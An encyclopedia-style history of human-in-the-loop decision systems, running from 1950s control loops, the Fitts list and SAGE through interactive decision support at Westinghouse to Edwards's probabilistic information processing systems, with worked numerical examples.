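# Human-in-the-loop decision making: its history and main system designs

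## Where the phrase comes from, and four ways to share a decision (1945 to 1960)

In human-in-the-loop decision making, a person and a machine, today nearly always a computer, each contribute part of the decision. For example, a doctor may read a scan after software has marked the suspicious areas, or a loan officer may consult a credit score. Engineers, psychologists and management scientists have designed such systems since the 1950s, at first for aircraft and air defence, then for business planning and later for medicine. In the strict sense, nothing happens until the person acts. Many writers use the phrase more loosely for any system that involves a person, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". Part of the ambiguity comes from the word "loop", which had an exact meaning in control engineering before anyone applied it to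 loans or diagnoses.

### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value, and an actuator acts to reduce the difference. It is a loop because each action changes what the sensor measures next. In a heated house, the thermometer, the thermostat's switch and the boiler serve as the sensor, controller and actuator. Engineers call the thing being controlled, such as a house, an aircraft or a refinery, the "plant", and they call the rule that turns a measurement into an action the "control law". *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists these terms alongside their modern equivalents in machine learning.

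In the 1940s many of these loops ran through a person. An anti-aircraft gunner saw the gap between his sight and the target, turned a handwheel to close it, and looked again. A plant operator who watches a pressure gauge and adjusts a valve does the same thing more slowly. Fitts (1951) wrote in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that a pilot keeping an aircraft in stable flight often acts as an "error-reducing servo" (a servo is a motor that feedback drives towards a set position). Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and led the working group of ten psychologists who wrote it for the US Air Navigation Development Board. When he wrote about hand controls for the Air Force, he organised the subject around "man as a link in a control system".

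Once the person counted as a link, engineers could ask about him what they asked about any other component, and above all how late he was. Call the desired value r, the actual value y and the error e = r − y. Suppose the operator corrects at a rate proportional to the error as it stood τ seconds earlier:

dy/dt = K · e(t − τ)

A large K means hard corrections. For this simple loop the textbook result is that errors die away only if K is positive and Kτ stays below π/2, about 1.57. Above that limit each correction comes so late that it feeds the swing it should damp. Fitts and his co-authors cite flight experiments in which the experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin. With a lag that long, K has to stay below about 1 per second, and a pilot who corrects much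 harder than that makes matters worse. (Lags in ordinary flying are shorter. The same report puts the floor for starting any control movement at a little over a tenth of a second.)

### Having control and having information

In an office, "keep me in the loop" means "keep me informed". A colleague copied on every email is in the loop, though nobody expects her to do anything. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of information loop from a control loop, though they doubt that the metaphor suits decision systems at all. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go out to actuators, so the person's action changes the outcome. A person in an information loop only receives news. One way to tell which loop someone is in is to imagine her answering "no" instead of "yes". If nothing later in the process would change, she is in an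 information loop, regardless of her official role.

A person can also have control without the information needed to use it. In the 1951 report, Fitts and his co-authors argued that a controller who is supposed to take over when the automatic equipment fails needs to understand the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. As Wilson and colleagues note, human-factors researchers of the 1990s who wrote about "out-of-the-loop" performance mostly meant an operator's loss of this understanding. Engineers who describe a system as "out of the loop", by contrast, usually mean that nobody controls its individual actions.

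The usual vocabulary for control has three terms. Hobbs and Li define a human-in-the-loop system as one that takes no action without a person's approval, and they think it suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person receives status updates and gives guidance; in common usage, the person can also stop it. They recommend this where people are too slow to approve every step. With the human out of the loop, the machine observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. This may be the only option when regular communication is impossible. *Automated decision-making* (2022) assigns quick decisions to the out-of-the-loop arrangement. Both works base their recommendations on the nature of the task, and neither reports an experiment comparing the three arrangements. Hobbs and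 Li ask for more research on how safety differs between them.

### The Fitts list

When a person and a machine share the loop, somebody has to decide which parts each will handle. The 1951 report addressed this question for air traffic control, and its answer became known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). The version in the report's summary lists six abilities for people and six for machines.

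| People surpass the machines of 1951 in | Machines surpass people in |
|---|---|
| detection | speed |
| perception | power |
| improvisation | routine work |
| long-term storage | short-term storage |
| induction | deduction |
| memory | doing several things at once |

The entries rest on comparisons between people and the machines of the time. On a dark night the human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away. People can recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and however dusty it is, which no instrument of the time could do. A machine could try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, while a person facing a new emergency could draw on similar ones. The report defined induction as forming a new principle from a mass of data, and no known machine had done this. Machines, however, did not get bored. They could also clear their short-term storage between jobs,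 which people find hard, and work on several problems at once, whereas a person who is concentrating is "essentially a one-channel computer".

Fitts and his co-authors also sketched four possible roles for people in a future control system. Machines might do everything; machines might do the work while people monitored them; people might perform certain critical functions in a semi-automatic system; or people might keep primary control, helped by better displays and computers. They objected most strongly to using people as monitors, because people become inattentive during long stretches of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people, with equipment that would, for example, make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with men moving the traffic and automatic devices guarding against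 collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute the claim about monitoring and wanted experiments to settle it.

Nehemiah Jordan made the main objection to the list in 1963. He argued that comparing a person with a machine at some task requires describing the task in terms that fit a machine. Once the description is good enough, an engineer can build the machine, so the person eventually loses every such comparison. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary instead of scoring them on one scale. Fitts himself had mostly reached the same view by then. In 1962 he called his attempt at a list trivial and somewhat misleading, and wrote that failure to build a machine as good as a person merely showed how little psychologists understood about the person.

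The objection is strong against anyone who uses the list as a recipe, but weaker against the 1951 report itself. The report credits people with flexibility and judgment because nobody could yet specify those abilities, and it warns that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. Machine learning now performs a kind of induction, so at least that entry is out of date. The list also compares abilities one at a time, although handing one of them to a machine changes the work that remains. This second weakness seems harder to repair. The report describes a pilot who relies so much on the autopilot that he loses his skill in manual flying, but the list doesn't account for such effects.

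### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air defence system for North America, put a division of this kind into practice. It grew out of Whirlwind, a digital computer that Jay Forrester helped to build at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019), in *Decision Systems Redux*, say SAGE was completed in 1962 and repeat Forrester's description of about 35 control centres, each 160 feet square and four storeys high, with some 80,000 vacuum tubes inside. They think it was probably the first computerised decision system to run on data.

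Radar stations sent their readings to a centre over telephone lines. A computer combined the readings into tracks, each with a position, course and speed, and drew them on the operators' screens. Once an officer had chosen an interceptor for a target, the computer calculated the interceptor's course to the target and could radio steering instructions to the aircraft. The operators watched the tracks and used a light gun, a hand-held pointer that registered a spot on the screen, to call up details or correct a track. They decided whether an unknown aircraft was friendly, and officers decided whether to commit a weapon and which one.

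The computer did the fast, repetitive and simultaneous work, while people identified aircraft and decided whether to attack, much as the 1951 list would suggest. Only some of this work formed a feedback loop in the engineer's sense. Guiding the interceptor did, because the radar measured its position, the computer worked out a heading, the aircraft turned and the radar measured again. Declaring an aircraft hostile was a single judgment based on evidence from several places, and no sensor measured afterwards how far off it had been.

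### Three questions to ask of any design

"Semi-automatic" is a fair name for SAGE, but it would also fit many systems that work quite differently. These systems are easier to tell apart by what the person supplies, when the person can intervene, and who has the final say.

The person may supply a goal, a fact about the case, a numerical estimate or a plain yes or no. In SAGE, operators identified aircraft and officers committed weapons. Giving an opinion before seeing the machine's answer is a different job from reviewing that answer afterwards, and a review that comes after the action can only lead to repair or compensation. Thomas Sheridan later arranged many such differences on a scale showing levels of automation.

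The final say is the power to decide what is done, including what happens when the person does nothing. In SAGE, if no officer committed an interceptor, none attacked. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes the opposite rule, in which a weapon with a human on the loop engages anything the automation classifies as a target unless the person aborts the engagement.

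The difference is easy to underestimate because the screen and buttons may look the same in both cases. Suppose a machine flags 100 objects as targets, 10 of them wrongly, and an overloaded operator fails to answer in 20 cases, including 2 of the wrong ones. If the weapon needs approval, it fires at none of those 20, and 18 real targets escape. If it fires unless somebody stops it, it hits all 20, including the 2 that were not targets. Which is worse depends on what the objects are. Either way, the designer settled those 20 cases in advance, and saying only that a human was involved leaves this out.

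### Four families of design

Four broad families of design answer these questions in different ways.

In interactive support, the person asks the questions, explores data and models through the computer, and can change direction at any point. J. C. R. Licklider sketched this way of working in 1960 and called it "man-computer symbiosis". The person makes the decision, and if she does nothing, there is no decision.

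In a judgmental system, people supply judgments, usually as numbers such as probabilities or values, and the computer then combines them into a conclusion. The combining rule determines the answer unless the organisation gives somebody the power to reject it. If nobody responds to the conclusion, action follows only if the conclusion triggers it automatically.

An expert system takes the facts of a case from its user, often through questions, and applies stored expert knowledge to recommend an answer. The user can intervene mainly at the end, by accepting or rejecting the recommendation, which has no effect if she ignores it.

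In an engaged system, the person works on the problem throughout, and both human and computer can propose, criticise and revise. The person usually has the final say, but the designer still has to plan for disagreements between the person and the computer.

No published classification appears to use these four names together. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, call the existing classification of techniques for human interaction with machine learning "sparse". "Expert system" is an established name. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) defines it much as above, as a program that mimics expert decision-making with if-then rules and a store of known facts. "Interactive support" is established too, though management scientists more often write "decision support system". Power and colleagues trace that field to Michael Scott Morton's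 early work on interactive computing for managers.

The literature has several other names for the designs grouped here as "judgmental" and "engaged". The judgmental family includes the "probabilistic information processing" systems of the 1960s and an aircraft-dispatching program called JUDGE. For engaged designs, works cited in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) use the terms "joint cognitive systems", "cooperative problem-solving systems" and "interactive critiquing". Researchers on automated planning prefer "mixed-initiative", which has a slightly different meaning. *RADAR-X* (2020) reviews traditional mixed-initiative planners, in which the program led the exchange and the user only advised it. It also presents a system in which the user can propose an alternative plan and debate it with the program until they reach consensus.

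## Interactive support: the person explores and decides (1960 to 1990)

Interactive support was the first of the four families to appear, and it grew out of a complaint about how people had to use computers in the 1950s. They worked a problem out in full, gave it to a programmer and came back days later for a printout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander directing a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time he receives 20 feet of printed numbers, which only suggest a tactic to simulate.

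Licklider also objected that a program could follow only the alternatives its programmer had foreseen, while people with a hard technical problem often don't know at the outset what the question is. He wanted them to work out the question by trial and error, using a computer fast enough to reveal flaws in their reasoning as they went.

### Licklider's division of labour

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent that time searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case he needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he had to spend several hours converting their figures before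 he could read off the answer in a few seconds.

If a machine had done all this clerical work instantly, Licklider would have finished the same thinking in 15 per cent of the time. But he was both the experimenter and the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also noticed that he had been choosing which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they would need, so faster calculation might change what people work on as well as how quickly they finish.

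In the partnership Licklider proposed, people set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle events that are individually rare but together too likely to ignore. The computer turns a hypothesis into a model, tests it against data, runs simulations, draws graphs and works out the consequences of a suggested action. He also allowed it some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". Much of this resembles the Fitts list, but the timing differs because the person's next request depends on what the computer has just shown her.

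Licklider contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, whose operators mostly did the tasks that engineers had been unable to automate. He expected the partnership to be temporary, since machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He also expected little interest from business. A company president would want such a computer "only as an avocation", he thought, because business decisions usually leave time for briefings and conferences.

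### Which decisions suit the design

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, supplied the vocabulary that brought the idea into business after all. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) he called a decision "programmed" to the extent that it is routine and somebody has worked out a definite procedure for it. Reordering a standard part is the usual example. The textbook formula for the cheapest order size is

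Q = √(2DK/h)

where D is yearly demand, K the cost of placing an order and h the cost of keeping one unit in stock for a year. With a demand of 1,200 units, $50 an order and $3 a unit, Q comes to 200. Whenever stock falls to a set level, a computer can order 200 more without asking anyone. A "nonprogrammed" decision is new, important or hard to pin down, and people have to fall back on general intelligence. Simon regarded the two as ends of a continuum.

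He also divided decision-making into three stages: intelligence, design and choice. In the intelligence stage, which uses the word in its military sense, a person looks for situations that call for a decision. In the design stage, they invent and analyse possible courses of action, and in the choice stage they select one. The stages nest, since a person designing a solution may need to go back and look for more facts.

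Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, combined Simon's continuum with Robert Anthony's classification of managerial work in a grid, which they filled with examples. They preferred "structured" and "unstructured" to Simon's terms, as words whose meanings depend less on computers.

| | Operational control: carrying out specific tasks | Management control: using resources well | Strategic planning: setting objectives and policies |
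|---|---|---|---|
| Largely structured | order entry, reordering stock | analysing budget variances, short-term forecasting | choosing a mix of tankers, siting a factory |
| Largely unstructured | job-shop scheduling, tracking a project's costs | preparing a budget, planning sales and production | mergers, new products |

A decision is fully structured if people can write rules for all three of Simon's stages, and semi-structured if they can do so for only one or two. If only the search for problems is unstructured, for instance, a manager can search with the computer's help and leave the design and choice to the program. Gorry and Scott Morton saw the greatest potential for interactive terminals in semi-structured decisions. In their February 1971 working paper, they called systems for the lower half of the grid "management decision systems". Power and colleagues credit the version published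 in *Sloan Management Review* later that year with the first use of "decision support system", although Scott Morton had written of "decision-support systems" in 1968.

According to Gorry and Scott Morton, companies had put nearly all their computing effort into the upper half of the grid, mostly into operational control, while the decisions that mattered to senior managers lay in the lower half. They expected the dividing line to move down. Reordering stock had once required the skilled judgment of a well-paid middle manager, but the order-size formula now did better on average for standard items. Building an interactive system speeds up this shift because the analyst has to model how the manager decides. Gorry and Scott Morton were relaxed about the consequences because they thought ten more problems were waiting for every one solved, though they offered no evidence. Like the Fitts list,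 the grid reflects what people knew how to specify at the time.

### Planning washing machines at Westinghouse

Scott Morton had already tried the idea on sales and production planning in doctoral research at Harvard in 1966 and 1967. *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* (Scott Morton and Stephens, 1968) describes the system, which served the laundry equipment division of Westinghouse, an American manufacturer. The division's marketing and production managers had to agree on sales, output and stock for every model and colour over the coming months. A plan that looked right for one washing machine could still be wrong overall, for example by exceeding the factory's capacity.

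The managers worked at a 21-inch screen with a keyboard and a light pen. A telephone line connected it to a pair of Univac 494 computers, which held the sales history, earlier production schedules and stock figures. A forecasting model supplied a first estimate of future sales. The marketing manager added what he knew about promotions and competitors, and the production manager added what he knew about the factory and its labour. They pointed at what they wanted instead of programming, and answers took one to ten seconds. The data were at least a week old, which mattered little for a plan covering several months.

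Scott Morton's 1971 book on the project, *Management Decision Systems*, has a chapter on how the managers had planned before and where the bottlenecks were. The 1968 paper describes what changed at each of Simon's stages. In the intelligence stage, the managers browsed the data and found more problems than before. In the design stage, graphs helped them by making trends and deviations stand out. In the choice stage, they tried several solutions in turn and spent much less time arguing about what each would do. Scott Morton and Stephens suggest that a staff analyst who used to interpret the figures and mediate between departments would have to find a different role.

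The people who reported these effects had built the system or worked for the company, and they had no comparison group. Their paper gives no figures for profits, stock levels or the accuracy of the plans. It supports the claim that the managers planned differently and considered more options, but the only evidence that the plans were better is the builders' impression. They were candid about this in places, and wrote that their success came "more, perhaps, as a matter of luck than deliberate design".

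### A what-if session

A small invented example shows how the work goes. Two managers are planning one model of washing machine for March, April and May. They start with 4,000 machines in stock, expect to sell 10,000, 12,000 and 9,000, and plan to make 10,000 each month. The factory can make at most 11,000. The computer's model is one line of arithmetic:

closing stock = opening stock + production − sales

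The managers first ask for the plan as it stands. The marketing manager then remembers an April promotion that should sell an extra 3,000 machines, and points to April to add them. The screen shows a shortage. The production manager asks what happens if the factory runs at full capacity in March and April. This removes the shortage but requires two months' overtime. Finally, they try moving the promotion to May, with full capacity in that month alone.

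| Request | March stock | April stock | May stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as it stands | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Promotion in April | 4,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Promotion in April, 11,000 made in March and April | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Promotion in May, 11,000 made in May | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Each row exists because somebody asked for it. The computer had no record of the promotion, and would have kept showing a healthy plan if the marketing manager had forgotten to mention it. It also didn't rank the last two rows. Moving the promotion would save a month of overtime, but a competitor might be planning a sale in April, and only the marketing manager could judge that. The division would have no new plan until the managers chose one.

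Scott Morton and Stephens called such systems "reactive". They already looked forward to "intelligent" ones that would follow the user's work and suggest alternatives. Designers pursued that aim later, in engaged systems.

### Data, models and dialogue

By the 1980s designers had a standard way to describe these systems. Ralph Sprague and Eric Carlson, in *Building Effective Decision Support Systems* (1982), divided them into data, models and dialogue, with software to manage each. In the washing-machine example, the data are the stock and sales figures, the model is the forecast and the line of arithmetic, and the dialogue is the person's interaction with the system through the pen and screen. Keeping these parts separate lets a designer replace the forecast without rebuilding the display. It also helps locate faults, since a bad plan may come from an old stock figure, a wrong equation or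 a misleading graph.

Steven Alter had meanwhile studied 56 systems and sorted them, in *Decision Support Systems* (1980), by how directly their output affected the decision. At one end, a "file drawer" system retrieves a record, such as the stock of one part. Data analysis systems manipulate such records, and analysis information systems combine several sources of data with small models. Accounting models calculate the results of a planned action from definitions, as in a budget. Representational models estimate uncertain consequences, such as a market's response to a price. Optimisation models search for the best solution within stated constraints. At the far end, a suggestion model works out a specific action for a fairly structured task, and the user has little left to do except accept or reject it. All seven types count as decision support, though the amount of work they leave to the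 person varies widely.

John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, asked why managers ignored most of the models management scientists offered them. Power and colleagues list four criteria from his 1970 article: robustness, ease of control, simplicity and completeness of relevant detail. A robust model rarely produces absurd answers. A manager controls a model if she knows how to set its inputs to make it behave as she believes the market does. Little defended this control, though it may seem to let managers obtain any answer they like, because a manager who cannot control a model won't use it, for fear that it will commit her to actions she doesn't believe in.

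His own example was an advertising model called ADBUDG. The manager estimates her product's market share at four levels of advertising, and the program fits a curve through her answers:

share = b + (a − b) · xᶜ / (d + xᶜ)

Here x is spending relative to today's level, b is the share with no advertising and a is the share with unlimited advertising. The other two answers determine c and d. Suppose she expects a share of 6 per cent with no advertising, 8 per cent at present spending, 9 per cent with 50 per cent more spending and 12 per cent with unlimited advertising. Then d is 2, c is about 1.71, and doubling the budget gives a share of about 9.7 per cent. The forecast uses no evidence beyond her four guesses, but the formula keeps her estimates consistent and lets her change one guess and see the effect at once.

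British evidence from the same period is consistent with Little's argument. *Bringing planning systems to the manager* (1974) reports a survey of 15 companies and a pilot interactive planning system, and concludes that managers' acceptance depends on whether the design suits them as users. Their acceptance does not show that a system leads to good decisions.

### Do the decisions improve?

Power and colleagues describe a 1969 study by Ferguson and Jones of a program for scheduling a job shop, a workshop that makes many different items to order. More than 300 managers and academics played the part of the manager and explored combinations of scheduling rules. The trials showed that the program was practical, but not that it improved schedules.

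Ramesh Sharda, Steve Barr and James McDonnell tested decision quality directly in *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (1988). Their review of earlier studies found mixed results. In their own experiment, teams of students ran simulated companies over a series of rounds, some with a decision support system and some without. The teams with the system made significantly more effective decisions and were more confident. They took longer at first, but the two groups' times later converged. This is better evidence than the Westinghouse report because it has a comparison group and a measured outcome. However, a business game suits a model unusually well because its market is itself a program with fixed rules.

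An aid that makes calculation easier can lead people to examine more information in the hope of choosing more accurately, or to do the same job with less work. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat tested this in *The Use of Information in Decision Making* (1992), where participants chose between alternatives with several attributes. Those who had a computer aid did not use more information than those without one, and they behaved as if saving effort mattered a good deal to them. The Westinghouse managers, by contrast, tried many more solutions than before. This may be because they were responsible for a real plan that two departments had to agree on, but no experiment tested that explanation. Designers cannot assume that people will use the time they save to think harder about a decision.

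When many people use the same aid, it can make each person a little more accurate but the group's average forecast less accurate, if it makes everybody wrong in the same direction. This is because the squared error of the group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their forecasts around that average. If the true figure is 3 and two people forecast 2 and 5, the members' average squared error is 2.5 and the spread is 2.25. Their average forecast is 3.5, and its squared error is 0.25.

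Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, tested whether letting people pick their own aids avoids this. In one experiment, 947 people predicted a US inflation figure before its release. In another, 1,198 people estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. Both crowds were more accurate when their members chose their aids than when the experimenters assigned the same aids at random. People chose a variety of aids rather than mostly choosing those that produced the best individual estimates, so they made different errors, which partly cancelled. Free exploration seems to benefit groups in a way that tests of single users would miss, though a committee watching one screen might lose some of that benefit.

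### Ackoff's objection

Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, was a sharp early critic of computer systems for managers. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) argued that managers suffered less from a lack of relevant information than from too much irrelevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages, and he estimated that he received 43 hours of unsolicited reading every week. He thought a useful system would filter and condense information.

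To show how much people could cut, Ackoff and his colleagues took four good articles and four poor ones from the literature of his field. Writers shortened each to two-thirds and one-third of its length only by deleting words, and also wrote an abstract. Students sat examinations that the original authors had set. Scores did not differ significantly between the full text and the version at one-third length. With only the abstract, students did worse on the good articles and better on the poor ones. Two students read each version of each article, and Ackoff conceded that the sample was too small for general conclusions.

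Ackoff also denied that managers know what information they need. He thought that people who don't understand something play safe and ask for everything. Marketing managers at an oil company named almost 70 variables that might predict a service station's sales. Researchers added about half as many again and built an equation with around 35 variables. A later team explained drivers' decisions to stop by how much time they would lose, and so predicted sales better with one variable, the flow of traffic.

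Ackoff's main target was the printed report, and an interactive display avoids the 600 pages by showing only what the user requests. This is a good answer to his complaint about volume, but it helps less when a manager asks the wrong question, because a purely interactive system selects information only by her requests. Ackoff wanted analysts to build and test a model of the decision before anyone specified the data. Gorry and Scott Morton recommended much the same in 1971. They agreed with him that most managers had no great need for more information, and argued that managers needed better ways to process what they had, which meant models.

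Scott Morton and Stephens wanted software that a busy executive with no knowledge of computers could use comfortably, but Ackoff thought such comfort dangerous. He described a company division that had spent about $2 million on equipment for controlling its stock. With graph paper and old daily reports, he found that the program used the maximum permitted stock as the reorder level, so it kept buying parts the division already had. The system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The managers could have asked the same simple questions but felt incompetent to do so. Ackoff proposed training managers to evaluate a system before installing it. He also proposed recording every decision with its predicted outcome so that someone could compare the prediction with what happened, a check that a what-if session does not include on its own.

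### The design today

People still use interactive support when they change a figure in a spreadsheet to see how it affects the total, but research has moved towards systems that make more of the choices. In 2019, Power and colleagues observed that programs were making many of the well-structured decisions that once needed a manager, and expected the range of such decisions to grow.

Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 90 studies from 2015 to 2025, of which 48 described an architecture they could classify. Seven systems returned only an output such as "disease" or "no disease". Another seven added an explanation, and seven more let the user correct the output and so improve the model. Eighteen added a layer of decision logic that scores possible actions and turns them into rankings, plans or recommendations, and nine added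 an "orchestrator" that decides which tools to call and in what order. Thus 27 of the 48, or 56 per cent, had a component that evaluates options, a job Licklider had given mainly to people. The reviewers favoured papers in highly ranked journals, and their search terms selected for human-centred AI, so the counts may not be representative of the systems used in ordinary offices.

Their terminology also differs from Hobbs and Li's. They call the user "out of the loop" when a system gives her an answer and an explanation but accepts no response from her, even though she makes the decision herself.

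Fanfani and colleagues illustrate the orchestrator with a city official who has to redesign bus routes because of roadworks. She marks the closed roads and asks for new plans. The program splits the request into tasks such as forecasting demand and simulating traffic, prompts her to refine her objectives, and returns a ranked list of plans with the trade-offs explained. She can choose from the list without requesting each calculation herself, as the Westinghouse managers had to.

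## Judgmental systems: people supply the judgments and the computer combines them (1962 onwards)

The managers at Westinghouse asked the computer for figures and then weighed them in their heads. Psychologists had been collecting evidence for more than a decade that people do this weighing badly. Judgmental systems use a formula for the weighing instead.

Much of the early evidence came from Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. In 1954 he compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a patient was schizophrenic, with those of a statistical formula that used the same information. The formula multiplied each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and added up the results. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, count about twenty comparisons. In each one, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians.

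*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of them, depending on the analysis, and people in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest showed little difference. Ayton and Pascoe's further claim that every later study found the formula superior is therefore too strong. These results still favour the formula, since it is usually cheaper.

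Part of the reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas doctors sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. But somebody has to describe the patient in numbers before the formula can be used, and Ayton and Pascoe point out that this can take considerable clinical skill. A system could therefore have people make the observations and the computer combine them.

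### Revising an opinion too little

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, found a related weakness in how people revise their opinions. Many of his experiments used bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws chips from it one at a time, putting each one back. A blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mainly blue bag, and a red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mainly red one. After five blue chips and one red, the odds on the mainly blue bag are

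(7/3)⁵ × (3/7) = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

which is about 97 per cent.

People who watch such draws usually favour the right bag, but not strongly enough. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an experiment with 60–40 bags in which one colour sometimes led by as many as 25 chips. For a lead that large, Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, gave the likelier bag a probability above 99.99 per cent. Participants said 80 to 90 per cent, a shortfall Edwards called "conservatism".

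People might misjudge how much each chip tells them, combine the chips badly, or avoid extreme numbers. A computer can help most if the fault lies in the combining. In *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference*, Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977) asked 90 students to judge which of two populations a series of painted sticks came from. Some students judged each stick separately, while others gave a running judgment based on all the sticks so far. The experimenters compared the answers with Bayes' theorem on a logarithmic scale, where a slope of 1 means perfect agreement. Judgments of single sticks had an average slope of 1.36, somewhat too extreme, and running judgments had a slope of 0.37. At that slope, evidence worth 100:1 moves a person only to about 5:1. A further group estimated the average strength of the evidence from the sticks so far, and the experimenters scaled this up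 to a total. This group did about as well as the students who judged sticks singly, so people seem able to average evidence better than they can accumulate it.

However, people revise their opinions too much when each item is nearly worthless as evidence, as Edwards (1965) had already reported in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*. According to Ayton and Pascoe, research on conservatism then dwindled. Psychologists had begun to doubt that judgments about bags of chips resembled ordinary ones, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people often neglect the prior probability, which can make them too confident.

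### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Edwards wrote in 1965 that military command systems gathered and displayed information by the latest methods, but the commander still looked at it and decided what to do, as Alexander the Great had. Edwards had proposed an alternative in 1962, the Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP.

In a PIP, experts take each report as it arrives and answer one question about it. How many times more likely would this report be if the hypothesis were true than if the alternative were true? The answer is a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the report is irrelevant, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. The computer then applies Bayes' theorem in its simplest form:

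final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose analysts want to know whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, and they start with even odds.

| Report | Likelihood ratio | Odds on an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1:1 | 50% |
| The army has cancelled all leave | 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Tanks are moving towards the border | 2 | 6:1 | 86% |
| The president has left on a long foreign tour | 0.5 | 3:1 | 75% |
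| Barracks are full at the weekend | 4 | 12:1 | 92% |

Each analyst judges a single report and does not have to decide how likely an attack is. The order of the reports does not affect the answer.

Edwards at first intended to ask people for the probability of a report under each hypothesis. Six experimenters tried this and found it impossible, because irrelevant detail kept changing the answer. In one of their examples, a cake at a diplomatic reception carries a flag surrounded by candied flowers. If the report specifies that the flowers are edelweiss, it becomes less probable under every hypothesis, though the detail adds no evidence about war. The detail reduces the probabilities in the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

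PIP also included a commander, an experienced officer who would watch the computer's conclusions and could veto any that were absurd given what he knew about the enemy. Edwards hoped he would seldom do so. The system's output might be probabilities for someone else to act on, the commander's own decisions or, in a very advanced version, decisions by the computer. The analysts who supplied the judgments did not have the final say in any version.

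### When one report repeats another

The last line of the example contains a mistake. If the army has cancelled all leave, the barracks will be full at the weekend whether or not an attack is coming. Once the analysts know about the leave, they learn nothing new from the full barracks, so the correct ratio for that report is 1. The odds should have stayed at 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. Multiplying by 4 counted the same fact twice and produced 12:1.

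Multiplication is valid only if the reports are "conditionally independent", meaning that once we assume a hypothesis is true, one report doesn't change the probability of another. Reports that tend to occur together can still be conditionally independent. Edwards's example was the Soviet Union cancelling army leave and recalling its diplomats. Both are more common before a war, but each is separate evidence of one. Dependence can also make evidence stronger. If a murder suspect is left-handed and the blow came from the left, the two facts together are far stronger evidence than either alone.

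Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, review experiments that used repetitive evidence. Domas and Peterson found in 1972 that PIP became too certain, and that unaided intuition did better than both PIP and a version of it that asked people to allow for the earlier reports when judging each new one. Schum, Southard and Wombolt had tried having people sort related reports into bundles and give one ratio for each bundle. With six reports this was no better than intuition, but its advantage grew with more reports. But the experimenters had told the participants which reports might be related. Analysts in a real headquarters would have to notice for themselves that today's report depends on one from two months ago.

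### The simulated crisis of 1975

Edwards's main test of PIP, reported in 1966, was set in an imaginary 1975. The participants studied a 50-page history of the intervening years, in which NATO had collapsed, China had defeated Russia in a border war and Japan had no armed forces. They then played duty officers in the Pentagon basement, where they received reports from radar, spies and satellites. For each report, they compared five possible wars with continued peace. Most of the reports meant very little. One described an increase in Soviet paratroop units, which agents had inferred from the output of parachute factories and military boot shops.

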